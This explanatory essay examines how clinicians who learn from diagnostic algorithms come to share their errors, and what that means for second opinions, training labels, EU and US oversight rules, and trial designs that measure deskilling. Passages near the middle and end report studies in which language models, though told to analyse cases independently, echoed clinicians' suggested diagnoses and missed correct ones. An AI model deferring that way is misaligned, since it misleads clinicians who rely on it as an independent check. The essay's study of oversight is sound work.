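Correlation neglect is treating overlapping evidence as separate confirmation. The second part of the Danish experiment by Huang and colleagues tested for it more directly. In the first part, doctors had responded less to an AI prediction than to an equally accurate dipstick result. In the second, all 372 doctors judged three more patients and saw both results, which always agreed. The researchers told half of the doctors that the AI had already taken the dipstick result into account, and the other half that it had not.

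If the AI has already used the dipstick result well, the dipstick adds no information. For doctors who had begun the experiment with the AI, a positive AI result should double the odds of infection and a positive dipstick should multiply them by 1.4. After two positive results, a doctor who starts with an estimate of 20% should therefore raise it to 33% if the AI has already used the dipstick result and to 41% if it hasn't. The two groups of doctors changed their estimates by almost the same amount, and the data rule out an average difference of more than about 3 percentage points in either direction.

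Correlation neglect also affected treatment. Some patients in the two parts of the experiment had the same symptoms and an equally informative AI result. The only difference was that doctors in the second part also saw a dipstick result that the AI had already used. When both results were positive, doctors prescribed antibiotics almost twice as often as after the AI result alone. The patients were hypothetical and at low risk, so few received antibiotics to begin with, and the experiment could not show whether a redundant negative result would have reduced prescribing.

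More than 75% of the doctors considered it important to see the dipstick result separately, even though the AI had used it. Fewer than 30% thought they could interpret it better than the AI. Huang and colleagues take this as a sign that doctors believed the dipstick result gave them extra information.

Once a clinician's judgement has converged with the algorithm's, their opinion overlaps with its estimate, as the dipstick result did. Suppose a GP and a calculator both put a patient's risk at 2%, below the threshold for referral. Their agreement is good evidence that the risk is low if the GP reached 2% separately, but hardly any evidence if the GP learned from the calculator to say 2% for such patients. Neither experiment tested this kind of overlap. But the Danish doctors ignored an overlap that the researchers had just described to them, so clinicians are unlikely to allow for one that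 built up over years without their noticing.

### Second opinions from colleagues

A patient who doubts one doctor can ask another, and hospitals settle hard cases by having several doctors discuss them. These checks work because different doctors make different mistakes. If the doctors have all learned from one algorithm, they share its mistakes and are less likely to catch them in each other's judgements.

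The same numbers show how much a group could lose if the doctors' errors were unrelated to one another before they used the algorithm, and each doctor afterwards gave roughly the algorithm's estimate plus some scatter of their own.

| Doctors whose estimates are averaged | Variance before convergence | Variance after convergence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.23 |
| 3 | 1.33 | 1.14 |
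| 5 | 0.80 | 1.07 |
| 10 | 0.40 | 1.01 |

Convergence on the algorithm helps when up to three doctors' judgements are averaged but hurts with four or more, because averaging removes only the scatter and leaves the algorithm's error, which the doctors now share. Ten doctors who had never seen the algorithm would easily beat it, but ten who had converged on it would only match it. Real doctors share some mistakes from the start because they have read the same textbooks, so convergence would begin to hurt at a larger number than four.

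This loss is theoretical for most patients, who see one doctor. It matters more when a hospital or developer treats a panel's opinion as the correct answer.

### When converged clinicians supply the next model's data

Developers often train and test medical models on clinicians' judgements, because nothing better exists. Agarwal and colleagues' panel of five is an example, and they note that the US Food and Drug Administration frequently uses similar standards to evaluate AI devices. Such a standard can expose a model's mistakes only if the clinicians who supply it don't make the same mistakes.

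Suppose 100 children have an obstructed kidney and a model detects 80 of them. Specialists who have never used the model detect 85, and their misses are unrelated to the model's, so they detect 68 of the 80 children the model detects and 17 of the 20 it misses. A hospital that takes the specialists' readings as the truth will calculate that the model detected 68 of 85 obstructions, or 80%, which is its true detection rate.

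Now suppose the specialists have worked with the model for years. They find 78 of the 80 obstructions that the model finds, but only 4 of the 20 that it misses. The hospital will calculate that the model found 78 of the 82 known obstructions, or 95%. The model has not changed, but it seems to have improved, so the hospital has less reason to look for its errors.

If developers then train a new model on these readings, the 20 children whom the old model missed are the most useful examples for correcting its mistake. Before convergence, 17 of them are labelled correctly and 3 are labelled healthy. Afterwards, 4 are labelled correctly and 16 are labelled healthy, so the new model learns to repeat the old one's mistake. The kind of inherited error seen in the tissue experiments then passes from the first model to clinicians and on to the second model, even if nobody uses the first one any more.

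The danger is smaller when the label comes from a test that clinicians' opinions can't influence. Huang and colleagues describe models that learn from urine cultures, in which a laboratory either finds bacteria or doesn't, but clinicians still decide who is tested. QCancer's developers counted bowel cancers that doctors diagnosed within two years. If GPs came to share a model's underestimate of the risk in one group of patients, they would refer fewer of them, and some of their cancers would be diagnosed only after the two years. The records would then support the low estimate. Economists call this the selective labels problem. It exists without any algorithm, but if clinicians' judgement converged with the algorithm's, the selection would follow the algorithm's errors.

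The overlap can also arise in the other direction, when a model receives the clinician's opinion before it answers. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, gave 61 difficult published cases to language models in 21 configurations. Each model first suggested diagnoses from the case description alone. It then received the description with a clinician's list of possible diagnoses and an instruction to do its own analysis. The share of answers that had at least three diagnoses in common with the clinician's list rose from 65.8% to 93.5%.

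When the clinician's list left out the correct diagnosis, the language models were on average 5.4 percentage points less likely to include it in their own answers. The drop was almost 30 points for GPT-4o but almost zero for Gemini 3 Pro, and newer models have since replaced most of those in the study. Three of the models regained the lost accuracy when told that the clinician was unsure. If a doctor types a suspected diagnosis into a language model and gets the same one back, the model may therefore just be repeating the doctor's suggestion. Calculators such as QCancer are less prone to this because GPs enter findings rather than opinions.

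### What EU and US rules require of the human reviewer

Lawmakers in Europe and the United States count on clinicians to check what software recommends. In both places, a clinician whose judgement has come to match the software's would probably satisfy the wording of the rules, even if they could no longer catch its mistakes.

The EU's AI Act sets requirements for AI systems that it classes as high-risk, which include much of the AI in medical devices. The law firm Osborne Clarke has published the current text in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Under Article 14, developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people in charge of oversight must be able to:

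- understand what the system can and can't do, and detect anomalies and unexpected performance;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse it, or stop the system.

Article 26 requires hospitals and other users to give the task to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these requirements for AI in medical devices until 2 August 2028.

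A clinician whose judgement has converged with the system's can do most of what Article 14 asks. They understand the system well, perhaps better than anyone else in the hospital, and are free to override it. But they will have difficulty detecting anomalies. If the system has always underestimated risk in some group of patients, and the clinician has learned to do the same, the system's output for those patients will look normal.

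Awareness of automation bias doesn't help either. Automation bias is reliance on the algorithm's output for the current patient, and a clinician can guard against it by making up their own mind first. But a clinician whose judgement has converged with the algorithm's will still reach the algorithm's answer without seeing it.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not require a medical reviewer's judgement to be independent of the system. The Act's closest requirement covers remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for areas such as policing and border control. Even these separate checks might not be independent, because both people could have learned from the same system.

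Article 15 addresses a form of the training data problem. Developers of high-risk systems that continue to learn after release must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. This could happen, for example, through the records of clinicians whose judgement has converged with the algorithm's. But developers fit many medical models once and replace them some years later with a version trained on newer records, and it is unclear whether the rule would cover that.

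In the United States, independent review can determine whether the FDA regulates the software at all. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts decision-support software from the rules for medical devices if it meets four criteria. The FDA explains how it interprets these criteria in its nonbinding guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026).

Software that analyses medical images can't be exempt under the first criterion, so a kidney scan model or a colonoscopy tool remains a device. A calculator that works from symptoms and blood tests may qualify. The fourth criterion requires the software to be intended to let health professionals "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on the recommendations when they decide about a patient.

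Independent review here means that the software shows enough of the basis for its recommendation for a clinician to judge it. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the FDA says software for time-critical decisions may fail this criterion, although the agency has not defined "time-critical". The National Law Review adds that the FDA will consider how automated the software is. Both factors concern whether clinicians can really review the reasons, not whether their judgement still differs from the software's.

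A GP who has learned a calculator's weights can review the findings behind a recommendation and agree with all of them because they match how the GP now thinks. This counts as independent review in the FDA's sense, but it would miss any errors in those weights. The gap matters more in the United States than a similar one would in Europe, because software that meets all four criteria is exempt from the FDA's device rules, leaving the clinician as one of the main safeguards.

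Lawmakers could reasonably argue that no rule can require a clinician to have an unusual opinion. A hospital can ask clinicians to record their own estimate before they see the algorithm's. This keeps the algorithm's estimate for that patient from influencing theirs, but it doesn't undo what they have already learned from using the algorithm.

### Is independence worth having?

A clinician's independence from the algorithm has little value if it means keeping worse judgement. Estimates chosen by rolling dice would have errors unrelated to any algorithm's, but they would be useless. In the QCancer experiment, GPs' initial estimates differed from the algorithm's by about 17 points, and much of that difference was probably the GPs' error.

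The earlier example supports this reply. Converging cuts the clinician's typical miss from 2 points to about 1.2, but raises the best possible team's typical miss from about 0.9 points to 1. The gain applies to every patient the clinician sees without the algorithm and every patient for whom the clinician ignores it. The loss affects only teams that give the clinician's estimate less than about 44% of the weight, and the radiologists studied by Agarwal and colleagues gave their own reading much more weight than that. In that study's data, most radiologists would have been more accurate if they had simply followed the AI.

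This reply is convincing about average accuracy, but hospitals also want a clinician involved in case the algorithm fails. Convergence can help or hurt in those cases, depending on when the fault began.

Convergence can make a new fault easier to spot. Before convergence, the clinician's estimate and the algorithm's typically differ by about 2.2 points, because both err and their errors are unrelated. Suppose a change in how a laboratory reports its results suddenly adds 3 points to the algorithm's output for some patients. A gap of 3 points is not unusual at this stage, so the clinician has no reason to suspect the algorithm. After convergence, the typical gap is about 0.7 points, so a sudden gap of 3 stands out. Mandy Rickard could anticipate how the kidney model would classify a scan, so she would have been well placed to notice if it had started to give odd results.

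When a clinician's judgement comes to match an algorithm's, the agreement hides any fault the algorithm had while the clinician was learning from it. If the algorithm always underestimated risk for women, or for a clinic's local patients, the clinician learns to underestimate it too and sees no difference between the two estimates. A fault that develops slowly may also be hidden if the clinician keeps learning from the algorithm as it drifts.

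The reply is also weaker where clinicians know something the algorithm doesn't. Clinical history, which the AI had no access to, made the radiologists more accurate, and they would lose that gain if convergence led them to neglect it. Little is lost through convergence when a calculator already uses nearly everything a GP can find out, because the GP's separate opinion adds little. Much more could be lost when an algorithm is given one image of a patient the doctor has known for ten years.

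## How can one tell whether this is happening?

Routine figures seldom reveal these changes. A department's accuracy can rise while its clinicians lose the ability to catch the algorithm's mistakes, and once an algorithm is in daily use, hardly anyone sees what clinicians would have judged without it. Researchers need to compare clinicians who use the algorithm with those who have not used it, and to measure more than accuracy.

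### One tool, four effects

Suppose a hospital introduced a diagnostic tool a year ago, and today four groups of similar clinicians judge similar patients. Clinicians who have never used the tool judge 70% of patients correctly, those using it for the first time today 78%, and those who have used it all year 75%. Those who used it all year but lost access this morning judge 66% correctly. Wang and Baiocchi's immediate, habituation, skilling and global effects (the last is the total effect of using the tool) are each the difference between two of these figures.

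| Effect | Comparison | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | Accuracy on first use − accuracy if never exposed | 78 − 70 = +8 |
| Habituation | Accuracy after long use − accuracy on first use | 75 − 78 = −3 |
| Global | Accuracy after long use − accuracy if never exposed | 75 − 70 = +5 |
| Skilling | Accuracy after long use, with the tool removed − accuracy if never exposed | 66 − 70 = −4 |

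Researchers who measured only the global effect would find that the tool adds 5 points, but they would miss that it adds 8 for a newcomer and that the hospital's clinicians now do worse without it than they would if the hospital had never bought it.

When the hospital takes the tool away, accuracy drops by 9 points, from 75% to 66%. Five of those points are the loss of the tool's help, and only the other 4 are deskilling. Trattner (2026), in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, a protocol for studying people who check facts with AI, calls the whole drop the tool-removal cost and warns that it measures neither skill loss nor dependence.

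All four figures have to come from the same date. If unexposed clinicians were right about 67% of patients a year ago and have since improved to 70% through experience, comparing the exposed clinicians' current 66% with the year-old figure would show a loss of 1 point instead of 4.

A habituation effect of −3 can have opposite causes. Clinicians may now follow the tool too readily, or they may have tired of it and started to ignore it. Wang and Baiocchi recommend interviews to find out which, but they also define effects that count only the decisions a tool changes, which can help to distinguish the two. Suppose clinicians make a yes-or-no decision for each patient, and on first use the tool leads them to change 16 decisions in 100, 12 correctly and 4 wrongly, for a net gain of 8. After a year it leads them to change 25 decisions in 100, 15 correctly and 10 wrongly, for a net gain of 5. They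 are following the tool more often but are worse at choosing when to follow it. If they had changed only 7 decisions, 6 correctly and 1 wrongly, the net gain would also be 5, but the problem would be that they were ignoring good advice.

Sometimes a tool instead does harm on first use and helps later. In that case, Wang and Baiocchi suggest that clinicians complete the learning period in realistic training sessions before they use the tool on patients.

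### Starting and stopping at random dates

A clinician can't be both a new and a long-standing user of a tool at the same time, so a trial has to use different clinicians for each. In a stepped wedge trial, which many hospitals already know, everyone begins without the new treatment and groups start using it at random dates. Wang and Baiocchi's "stepped double wedge" adds groups that begin with the tool and lose it at random dates, along with one group that always has it and one that never does. The table shows a version with three periods.

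| Group | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Position in period 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | off | off | off | Never exposed |
| Starts in period 3 | off | off | on | First use |
| Starts in period 2 | off | on | on | Second period of use |
| Always | on | on | on | Long use |
| Stops in period 3 | on | on | off | Has just lost the tool |
| Stops in period 2 | on | off | off | Lost the tool a period ago |

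The average accuracy of four of these groups in period 3 is enough to calculate all four effects. Wang and Baiocchi's formula for the skilling effect uses only clinicians who have just lost the tool. The group that lost it earlier would also show whether skill comes back, which the colonoscopy studies did not establish.

The design needs many clinicians. Wang and Baiocchi illustrate it with 20 clinicians and five periods, and their formula assigns about three to the group that never uses the tool and one or two to each group that stops using it. Each estimate of the skilling effect would depend on those one or two people. By the last period, about a quarter of the clinicians would contribute to the estimate of the global effect, compared with all of them in a trial that gave the tool to half.

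The design also has practical difficulties. The hospital's software has to store a schedule for each clinician and switch the tool on and off accordingly. Clinicians who have never used the tool may pick up habits from colleagues who have, and if the tool recommends intensive care for more patients, its users may fill beds that other clinicians wanted. Where either is likely, Wang and Baiocchi advise randomising whole sites. The design also assumes that the algorithm stays the same throughout, so it can't be updated partway.

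A department with few clinicians could keep just four groups, in which clinicians never use the algorithm, always use it, start using it in the last period, or stop using it in the last period. This design measures each effect at only one date, but it would allow groups of five with 20 clinicians.

### Why randomising patients misleads

Randomising patients is much easier than randomising clinicians. The software can show the tool for patients with even record numbers and hide it for the rest, so every clinician works both with and without it. This design is sound for a drug, because one patient's tablet does not affect another patient, but clinicians can carry over what they learn from the tool to patients they judge without it.

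Suppose the clinicians in the example use the tool for half of their patients all year, and that this changes their judgement as much as full use would. They are right about 75% of patients with the tool and 66% without it, so the researchers report a gain of 9 points. The true gain over a hospital that never adopted the tool is 5 points. The reported gain is too large because the tool had already changed the clinicians' judgement of patients seen without it, so the care of those patients was not a normal baseline. If half the exposure changes clinicians' judgement only half as much, the figures become 76.5% and 68%, and the reported gain is 8.5 points.

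A trial that compares clinicians' accuracy with and without the tool underestimates its benefit if they have already learned from it. If their unaided accuracy has risen from 70% to 74%, and their accuracy with the tool is 75%, the trial shows a gain of 1 point, and the hospital may scrap a tool that raised accuracy by 5 points.

Patient-by-patient trials can mislead even when unaided judgement stays the same. In one of Wang and Baiocchi's models, clinicians agree with the tool more often when they see it for a larger share of patients. Suppose the tool is right about 80% of patients and full use raises agreement by an extra 10 points. Each switch to the tool's answer raises the chance of being right from 20% to 80%, so accuracy rises by 6 points. In a trial that shows the tool for half of the patients, agreement rises by only 5 points and accuracy by 3, so the trial understates the benefit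 of full use by 3 points.

Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, make the same criticism of a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, where one judge saw a computed risk score for defendants with even case numbers and none for the others. They point out that a judge who wants to be consistent might ignore the score, or might "infer patterns for cases where they don't see the score". Either would make the judge's decisions in the two sets of cases more alike. The trial's researchers looked for carry-over between cases and found none, but acknowledged that their test might have been too weak to detect it.

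In a small trial, randomising patients can still be the better way to estimate the global effect alone, because the resulting bias may add less error than chance does when clinicians are split into many groups. In Wang and Baiocchi's simulations of growing agreement, the stepped double wedge was more accurate only with more than about 830 clinicians when full use raised agreement by 10 points, and more than about 175 when it raised agreement by 20. The median trial in their review had 89 participants. But randomising patients gives no straightforward estimate of the skilling effect, however many clinicians take part.

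Only about 51 of the 274 trials in the review, 149 of which were in medicine, dealt with adaptation. The count is approximate because an AI research tool did the first sorting and a researcher corrected 36 of its entries on this point, but it is clearly low. Fifty-two trials randomised individual decisions. Another 65 had each participant work both with and without the tool being tested, in random order. In the second half of such a trial, everyone working unaided has already used the tool, so there are no unexposed clinicians to compare them with at that point.

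### What accuracy leaves out

The skilling effect measures outcomes, so it can't show why a clinician got worse, or whether a clinician whose accuracy did not fall still judges independently of the algorithm. In the table's example, an algorithm is right about 80 of 100 patients, and four clinicians assess the same patients unaided.

| Clinician | Right, of the 80 the algorithm gets right | Right, of the 20 it gets wrong | Accuracy | Skilling effect | Agrees with the algorithm |
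|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never exposed | 56 | 14 | 70% | | 62% |
| Has become careless | 53 | 13 | 66% | −4 | 60% |
| Has converged and got worse | 64 | 2 | 66% | −4 | 82% |
| Has converged with no change in accuracy | 68 | 2 | 70% | 0 | 86% |

The careless clinician and the one who converged and got worse have the same skilling effect but need different help. More unaided practice might restore the careless one's habits, while the one who converged needs to see cases where the algorithm was wrong. The last clinician has a skilling effect of zero, so a test of accuracy would show no change, but this clinician now catches only 2 of the algorithm's 20 mistakes, down from 14.

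Researchers therefore need four further measures, all taken without the tool:

- the gap between clinicians' estimates and the algorithm's, with its direction as well as its size;
- the gap between clinicians' estimates and what happened to the patients;
- the weight that clinicians give to each cue, which the regression methods of the lens model can recover;
- how often clinicians agree with the algorithm about patients it gets wrong, counting missed cases and false alarms separately.

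No single measure is enough, but different changes leave different patterns.

| What has happened to the clinician | Gap to the algorithm | Gap to outcomes | Cue weights | Agreement where the algorithm is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has lowered every estimate towards the algorithm's | Smaller | Smaller if the algorithm's general level is right | Unchanged | Higher for missed cases, lower for false alarms |
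| Has absorbed the algorithm's judgement, mistakes included | Smaller | Usually smaller | Closer to the algorithm's | Higher |
| Has improved through ordinary experience | Smaller | Smaller | Closer to those that fit outcomes | Lower |
| Has lost skill generally | Larger | Larger | Less consistent | Little change |

Ordinary experience also brings clinicians' judgements closer to the algorithm's, because as both become more accurate, they become more alike. To distinguish convergence from this effect, one can check whether clinicians come to share the algorithm's mistakes.

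The gap between clinicians' estimates and patients' outcomes is the hardest to measure. Trattner suggests the Brier score, the average of (estimate − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if not. Lower scores are better. If 8 in 100 patients have a disease, a clinician who says 8% for each of them scores 0.0736 on average, and one who says 4% scores 0.0752. A few hundred patients would not reliably show which clinician was closer. Comparing clinicians' estimates with the observed rate in a large group of past patients with the same findings is more efficient. Trattner also warns against treating a slider from "guessing" to "certain" as a probability, so clinicians should state a number, such as how many of 100 such patients have the disease.

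Where clinicians give a yes or no, researchers have to count false alarms as well as misses. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, a paper on how organisations can keep people able to check automated work, recommend a measure from signal detection theory:

d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve. A clinician who detects 79% of obstructed kidneys, with false alarms in 20% of healthy ones, has a d′ of 1.64. If the same clinician later detects 50%, with false alarms in 5%, d′ is still 1.64. Detection has fallen only because the clinician now demands more evidence before calling a kidney obstructed. A fall in d′ would mean that the clinician had become worse at telling obstructed kidneys from healthy ones.

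Gan and Gan also propose testing clinicians alone, the algorithm alone and the two together on the same cases. If their errors are unrelated and clinicians use the algorithm's output well, the squares of d′ add up:

(d′ together)² = (d′ of clinicians)² + (d′ of the algorithm)²

If clinicians score 1.64 and an algorithm scores 2.5, the two together should reach 2.99, which means detecting 91% of obstructions with 5% false alarms. If together they detect only 80%, they do no better than the algorithm alone. Either the clinicians are making the same mistakes as the algorithm or they are deferring to it when they should not. The formula can't be used to distinguish these explanations, and it assumes the algorithm shows a graded score rather than a simple alert. Still, a shortfall that grows from year to year would be a good reason to look further.

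### Baselines before anyone sees an output

These comparisons depend on knowing how clinicians judged before the algorithm influenced them. Researchers often set this baseline at the start of routine use, which is too late for many algorithms. Mandy Rickard's practice at SickKids, for example, changed while the kidney model was still in its silent trial. According to SickKids, her team worried that such changes could do harm if nobody observed and documented them.

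Even in a silent trial, someone oversees the model, investigates its odd results and judges whether it or the clinician was right. In a small specialty these people often treat the patients too, so the algorithm can influence clinicians before it goes live. Suppose clinicians' estimates begin an average of 17 points away from the algorithm's, and the gap narrows to 13 during the silent trial. If researchers take their baseline on the day the algorithm goes live and find a gap of 12 a year later, they will report a shift of 1 point instead of 5. A late baseline can hide deskilling in the same way.

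A hospital cannot assume that the algorithm's output was really hidden from clinicians in someone else's silent trial. According to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026), a global review of these trials found no clear guidelines and wide variation in how researchers run them. Some do hide the output properly. In a British evaluation of software that flags abnormal chest X-rays, described in *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, neither radiologists nor clinicians could see the output, and reviewers examined it afterwards from anonymised data. This was meant to protect patients, but it would also preserve a baseline of unaided judgement, provided that the reviewers were not the radiologists whose judgement researchers later wanted to measure.

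Labelling scans for the developers can change clinicians' judgement before a model exists. Researchers can test these clinicians before they start labelling, or the developers can recruit labellers from another hospital.

Once an algorithm is in use, it is too late to measure how its users judged cases before they started using it. The next best comparison is with similar clinicians elsewhere who have never used it, with both groups judging the same cases. This is weaker evidence than such a baseline, because any difference might reflect training, local habits or the patients each group usually sees.

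### A check that a department could run

Few departments could run a stepped double wedge trial, but most could test their own clinicians. Suppose 20 clinicians are about to get an algorithm that estimates the chance of an obstructed kidney. A workable check, drawn partly from Gan and Gan's and Trattner's proposals, would go like this:

1. Before any labelling or silent trial, someone outside the clinic collects 200 past patients whose outcome came from surgery or a definitive test, not from a colleague's opinion. The developers agree not to train the algorithm on them.
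2. The organiser divides the patients into two sets of 100 that are similar in difficulty. Half of the clinicians judge one set and half judge the other. For each patient they write down a probability and say whether they would order a scan, and nobody tells them the answers.
3. The organiser runs the algorithm on both sets, out of the clinicians' sight, and notes which patients it gets wrong.
4. The department keeps a record of who sees the algorithm's output, including during the silent trial, and how many patients each clinician assesses without it.
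5. After a year of routine use, the clinicians swap sets and judge the new patients with the algorithm off.
6. About 20 clinicians at a hospital without the algorithm take both tests on the same dates.

At a minute per patient, each test takes under two hours. Swapping the sets prevents an easier second test from looking like an improvement. Withholding the answers prevents clinicians from learning from feedback, but taking a test is still practice, which is one reason to have the other hospital take it too. For studies with several rounds, Trattner also suggests leaving some participants out of the earlier ones.

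The record of unaided work in step 4 is easy to neglect. Gan and Gan describe how, in 2013, the American aviation regulator encouraged airlines to have pilots fly by hand more often. Three years later, government auditors found that the regulator was not well placed to determine how often pilots did so. Without a record of unaided work, a department that found a decline could not tell whether the clinicians who practised unaided most often had avoided it.

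A test of this size can give some information about the department but little about any one clinician. Gan and Gan calculate that even a test with 100 abnormal and 100 normal cases gives a d′ with a standard error of about 0.25. A clinician who detected 50% of abnormal cases on one such test would have to detect only about 24% on the next, with the same false-alarm rate, before chance became an unlikely explanation. It would be unfair to retrain or discipline anyone because of a smaller change.

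Averaging over the 20 clinicians helps more for some measures than for others. If the algorithm is wrong about 20 patients in each set, and clinicians at first agree with it about 30% of them, chance would rarely make the changes at the two hospitals differ by more than about 9 points. A rise to 50% would be clear. For overall accuracy, the margin is about 4 points, so the skilling effect of −4 in the earlier example would be barely detectable. Clinicians also differ in how much they change, which widens both margins. Agreement on the algorithm's mistakes is the best main measure for a department to choose in advance, because it is likely to change more and bears directly on whether clinicians can still act as a check. A result too small to distinguish from chance doesn't show that nothing has changed. Trattner advises researchers to decide beforehand how large a difference would matter,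 and to claim that two groups perform equally well only if the data rule out a difference of that size.

Departments will probably also want to know whether their weaker clinicians changed most. To check this, the organiser can rank clinicians on half of the baseline patients and measure their change from the other half. Using the same baseline score for both steps gives a false answer. *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (2026), a study of radiologists, explains that an unusually poor reading would both lower the reader's measured ability and inflate the measured improvement.

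The timing of the second test affects what it measures, because a habit of waiting for the algorithm's answer may fade once the algorithm is off. A hospital that worries about a sudden software failure should test on an ordinary working day. One that wants to measure lasting change can switch the algorithm off for some clinicians and test them after 7 to 14 days, the interval Trattner suggests. A test at that point can't show what will remain after several months.

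Clinicians also try harder when they know someone is testing them. A formal test can reveal that they have learned the algorithm's mistakes, but it may therefore miss a loss of everyday vigilance, such as searching less of an image. To detect this, a department that reads scans could add past scans with known abnormalities to the ordinary worklist on days when the algorithm is off. Gan and Gan recommend planting cases this way where natural errors are rare. The clinicians would have to agree in advance, and someone would have to remove each planted scan before its report reached a patient's record.

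## Can clinicians learn from an algorithm and still disagree with it?

They probably can, but no trial has followed clinicians for long enough to show which practices help. Most of the evidence comes from single sessions, and much of it measures reliance, meaning whether clinicians follow bad advice about the current patient. Clinicians may also repeat the algorithm's mistakes later, when working without it, and a practice that helps with one problem may do little for the other.

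### Judging the patient before seeing the output

People's estimates tend to stay close to the first answer they see, an effect called anchoring. A clinician who sees the algorithm's output first may look for reasons to agree with it. Writing down an estimate beforehand gives the clinician practice at judging risk and an answer to compare with the algorithm's.

Two randomised experiments have compared judging a case before seeing an algorithm's suggestion with judging it afterwards. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, asked 153 primary care physicians to diagnose 12 photographs of skin conditions with an AI that was right about 79% of the time. Some physicians gave a diagnosis before they saw the AI's suggestion. Others saw the suggestion first, then reconsidered with it hidden. The two groups' final diagnoses were about equally accurate.

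The order did seem to affect how physicians used the AI. Xu and colleagues called physicians deferential if they gave correct answers only where the AI was also correct. When a language model explained the AI's suggestion, showing the suggestion first raised the share of deferential physicians by 19 percentage points. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, which discusses the version of the study published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, concludes that doctors' ability to catch AI errors depends on thinking for themselves first.

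That conclusion is too strong for the data. The researchers split the physicians among eight combinations of order and explanation, with about 19 in each, so 19 percentage points is about four people. The measure is also crude, because it can count a physician who ignored the AI as deferential. Each physician saw two or three images that the AI got wrong. Before seeing any suggestion, physicians put the right condition first for only 11.5% of images, so one who ignored the AI would get all of those two or three wrong about three times in four.

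Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, found some advantage in showing physicians the AI's analysis first. Seventy American physicians worked through up to six written cases in an hour with a specially instructed version of GPT-4. Those who saw its analysis first scored 85%. Those who wrote their own answers first averaged 75% on their own and 82% after revising them with the AI, and the difference between 85% and 82% could easily be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that would affect a patient most, physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher (95% interval 1.1 to 16). The true margin of error is probably wider, because the researchers randomised sessions of up to five physicians but compared these scores case by case.

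The AI alone scored about 90% in this trial, so physicians who stayed close to their own first answers were staying close to answers weaker than the AI's. Similarly, according to *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*, Peng Liu's team reviewed 52 clinical studies and found that clinicians did better when they considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when they considered one after the other.

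Writing an estimate first also takes time. Physicians in Everett's trial spent about a minute longer on each case, or a minute and a half excluding the six who didn't follow the instructions. But these were complex cases with written reasoning, and a GP who only has to enter a number would need a few seconds.

Typing the estimate into a language model can also influence the model's answer. The researchers in Everett's trial instructed the AI to analyse each case independently. In a sample of 58 cases, its list still contained all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when it had received them, compared with 3% when it had not. One set of instructions used by Lopez and colleagues avoids this by having the model finish its analysis before the clinician pastes in their reasoning. Alternatively, a clinician can write the estimate somewhere the model can't read it.

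Clinicians who make their own estimate before seeing the algorithm's can still learn its judgement. The GPs in the QCancer experiment always estimated first, and their estimates still moved closer to QCancer's. The same happened to the people whom Glickman and Sharot exposed to an algorithm that overestimated. Estimating first does give a department a record of what clinicians thought before they saw each output, which it can compare with patients' outcomes.

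### Warning people about errors

In 2026, Vicente and Matute tested whether a warning could stop people from inheriting an AI's mistakes. They reused their earlier task, in which people classify tissue samples first with an AI that is always wrong about one kind of sample, and then without it.

The first experiment had 175 students. One group read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, another read that 80% were correct, and a third received neither figure. The second and third experiments had 198 and 243 online volunteers and used a more general warning that AI systems are not infallible and can be biased. The third experiment also had a group that received the warning but never the AI. The table gives each group's error rate on the kind of sample that the AI got wrong.

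| Experiment | Group | With the AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| 1 | Read "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| 1 | Read neither | 29% | 19% |
| 2 | General warning | about 17% | about 14% |
| 2 | No warning | about 30% | about 28% |
| 3 | General warning | 32% | 15% |
| 3 | No warning | 35% | 24% |
| 3 | General warning, never had the AI | 4% | 6% |

In all three experiments, people who had read about the risk of error made fewer errors after the algorithm was removed. The individual comparisons are weak, and in the first and third experiments the difference was not statistically significant after Vicente and Matute corrected for the number of comparisons. The combined evidence is more convincing. On average, the warning reduced errors after removal by about 12 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly 6 to 17.

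The warning protected people only partly. In the third experiment, warned people made eight times as many errors with the AI as people who worked alone, and almost as many as those without a warning. After the AI was removed, they still made errors on 15% of these samples, against 6% for people who had never used it. Vicente and Matute stress that this last difference was not significant, but the rate was more than twice as high, so the result is poor evidence that the warning had removed the problem. The warning also did not clearly change how people classified samples that were half dark and half light. In the second experiment, warned people put 59% of these in the category the AI had favoured, compared with 66% for unwarned people.

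Vicente and Matute recommend the wording "20% wrong" over the equivalent "80% correct" because only the students who read "20% wrong" did significantly better than those who read neither figure. The two groups that read a figure did not differ significantly from each other, so it is uncertain whether "20% wrong" is the better wording.

Clinicians may also benefit more from knowing which patients an AI gets wrong than from knowing how often it is wrong. Students who had read neither figure guessed that 22% of its recommendations were wrong, close to the true 17%, but they followed the wrong ones more than anyone else. A warning that identified the patients affected would probably help more. For example, a GP who learns that the older QCancer equations now underestimate the risk of most cancers knows to adjust the figures upwards. But somebody has to discover the error before anyone can issue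 such a warning.

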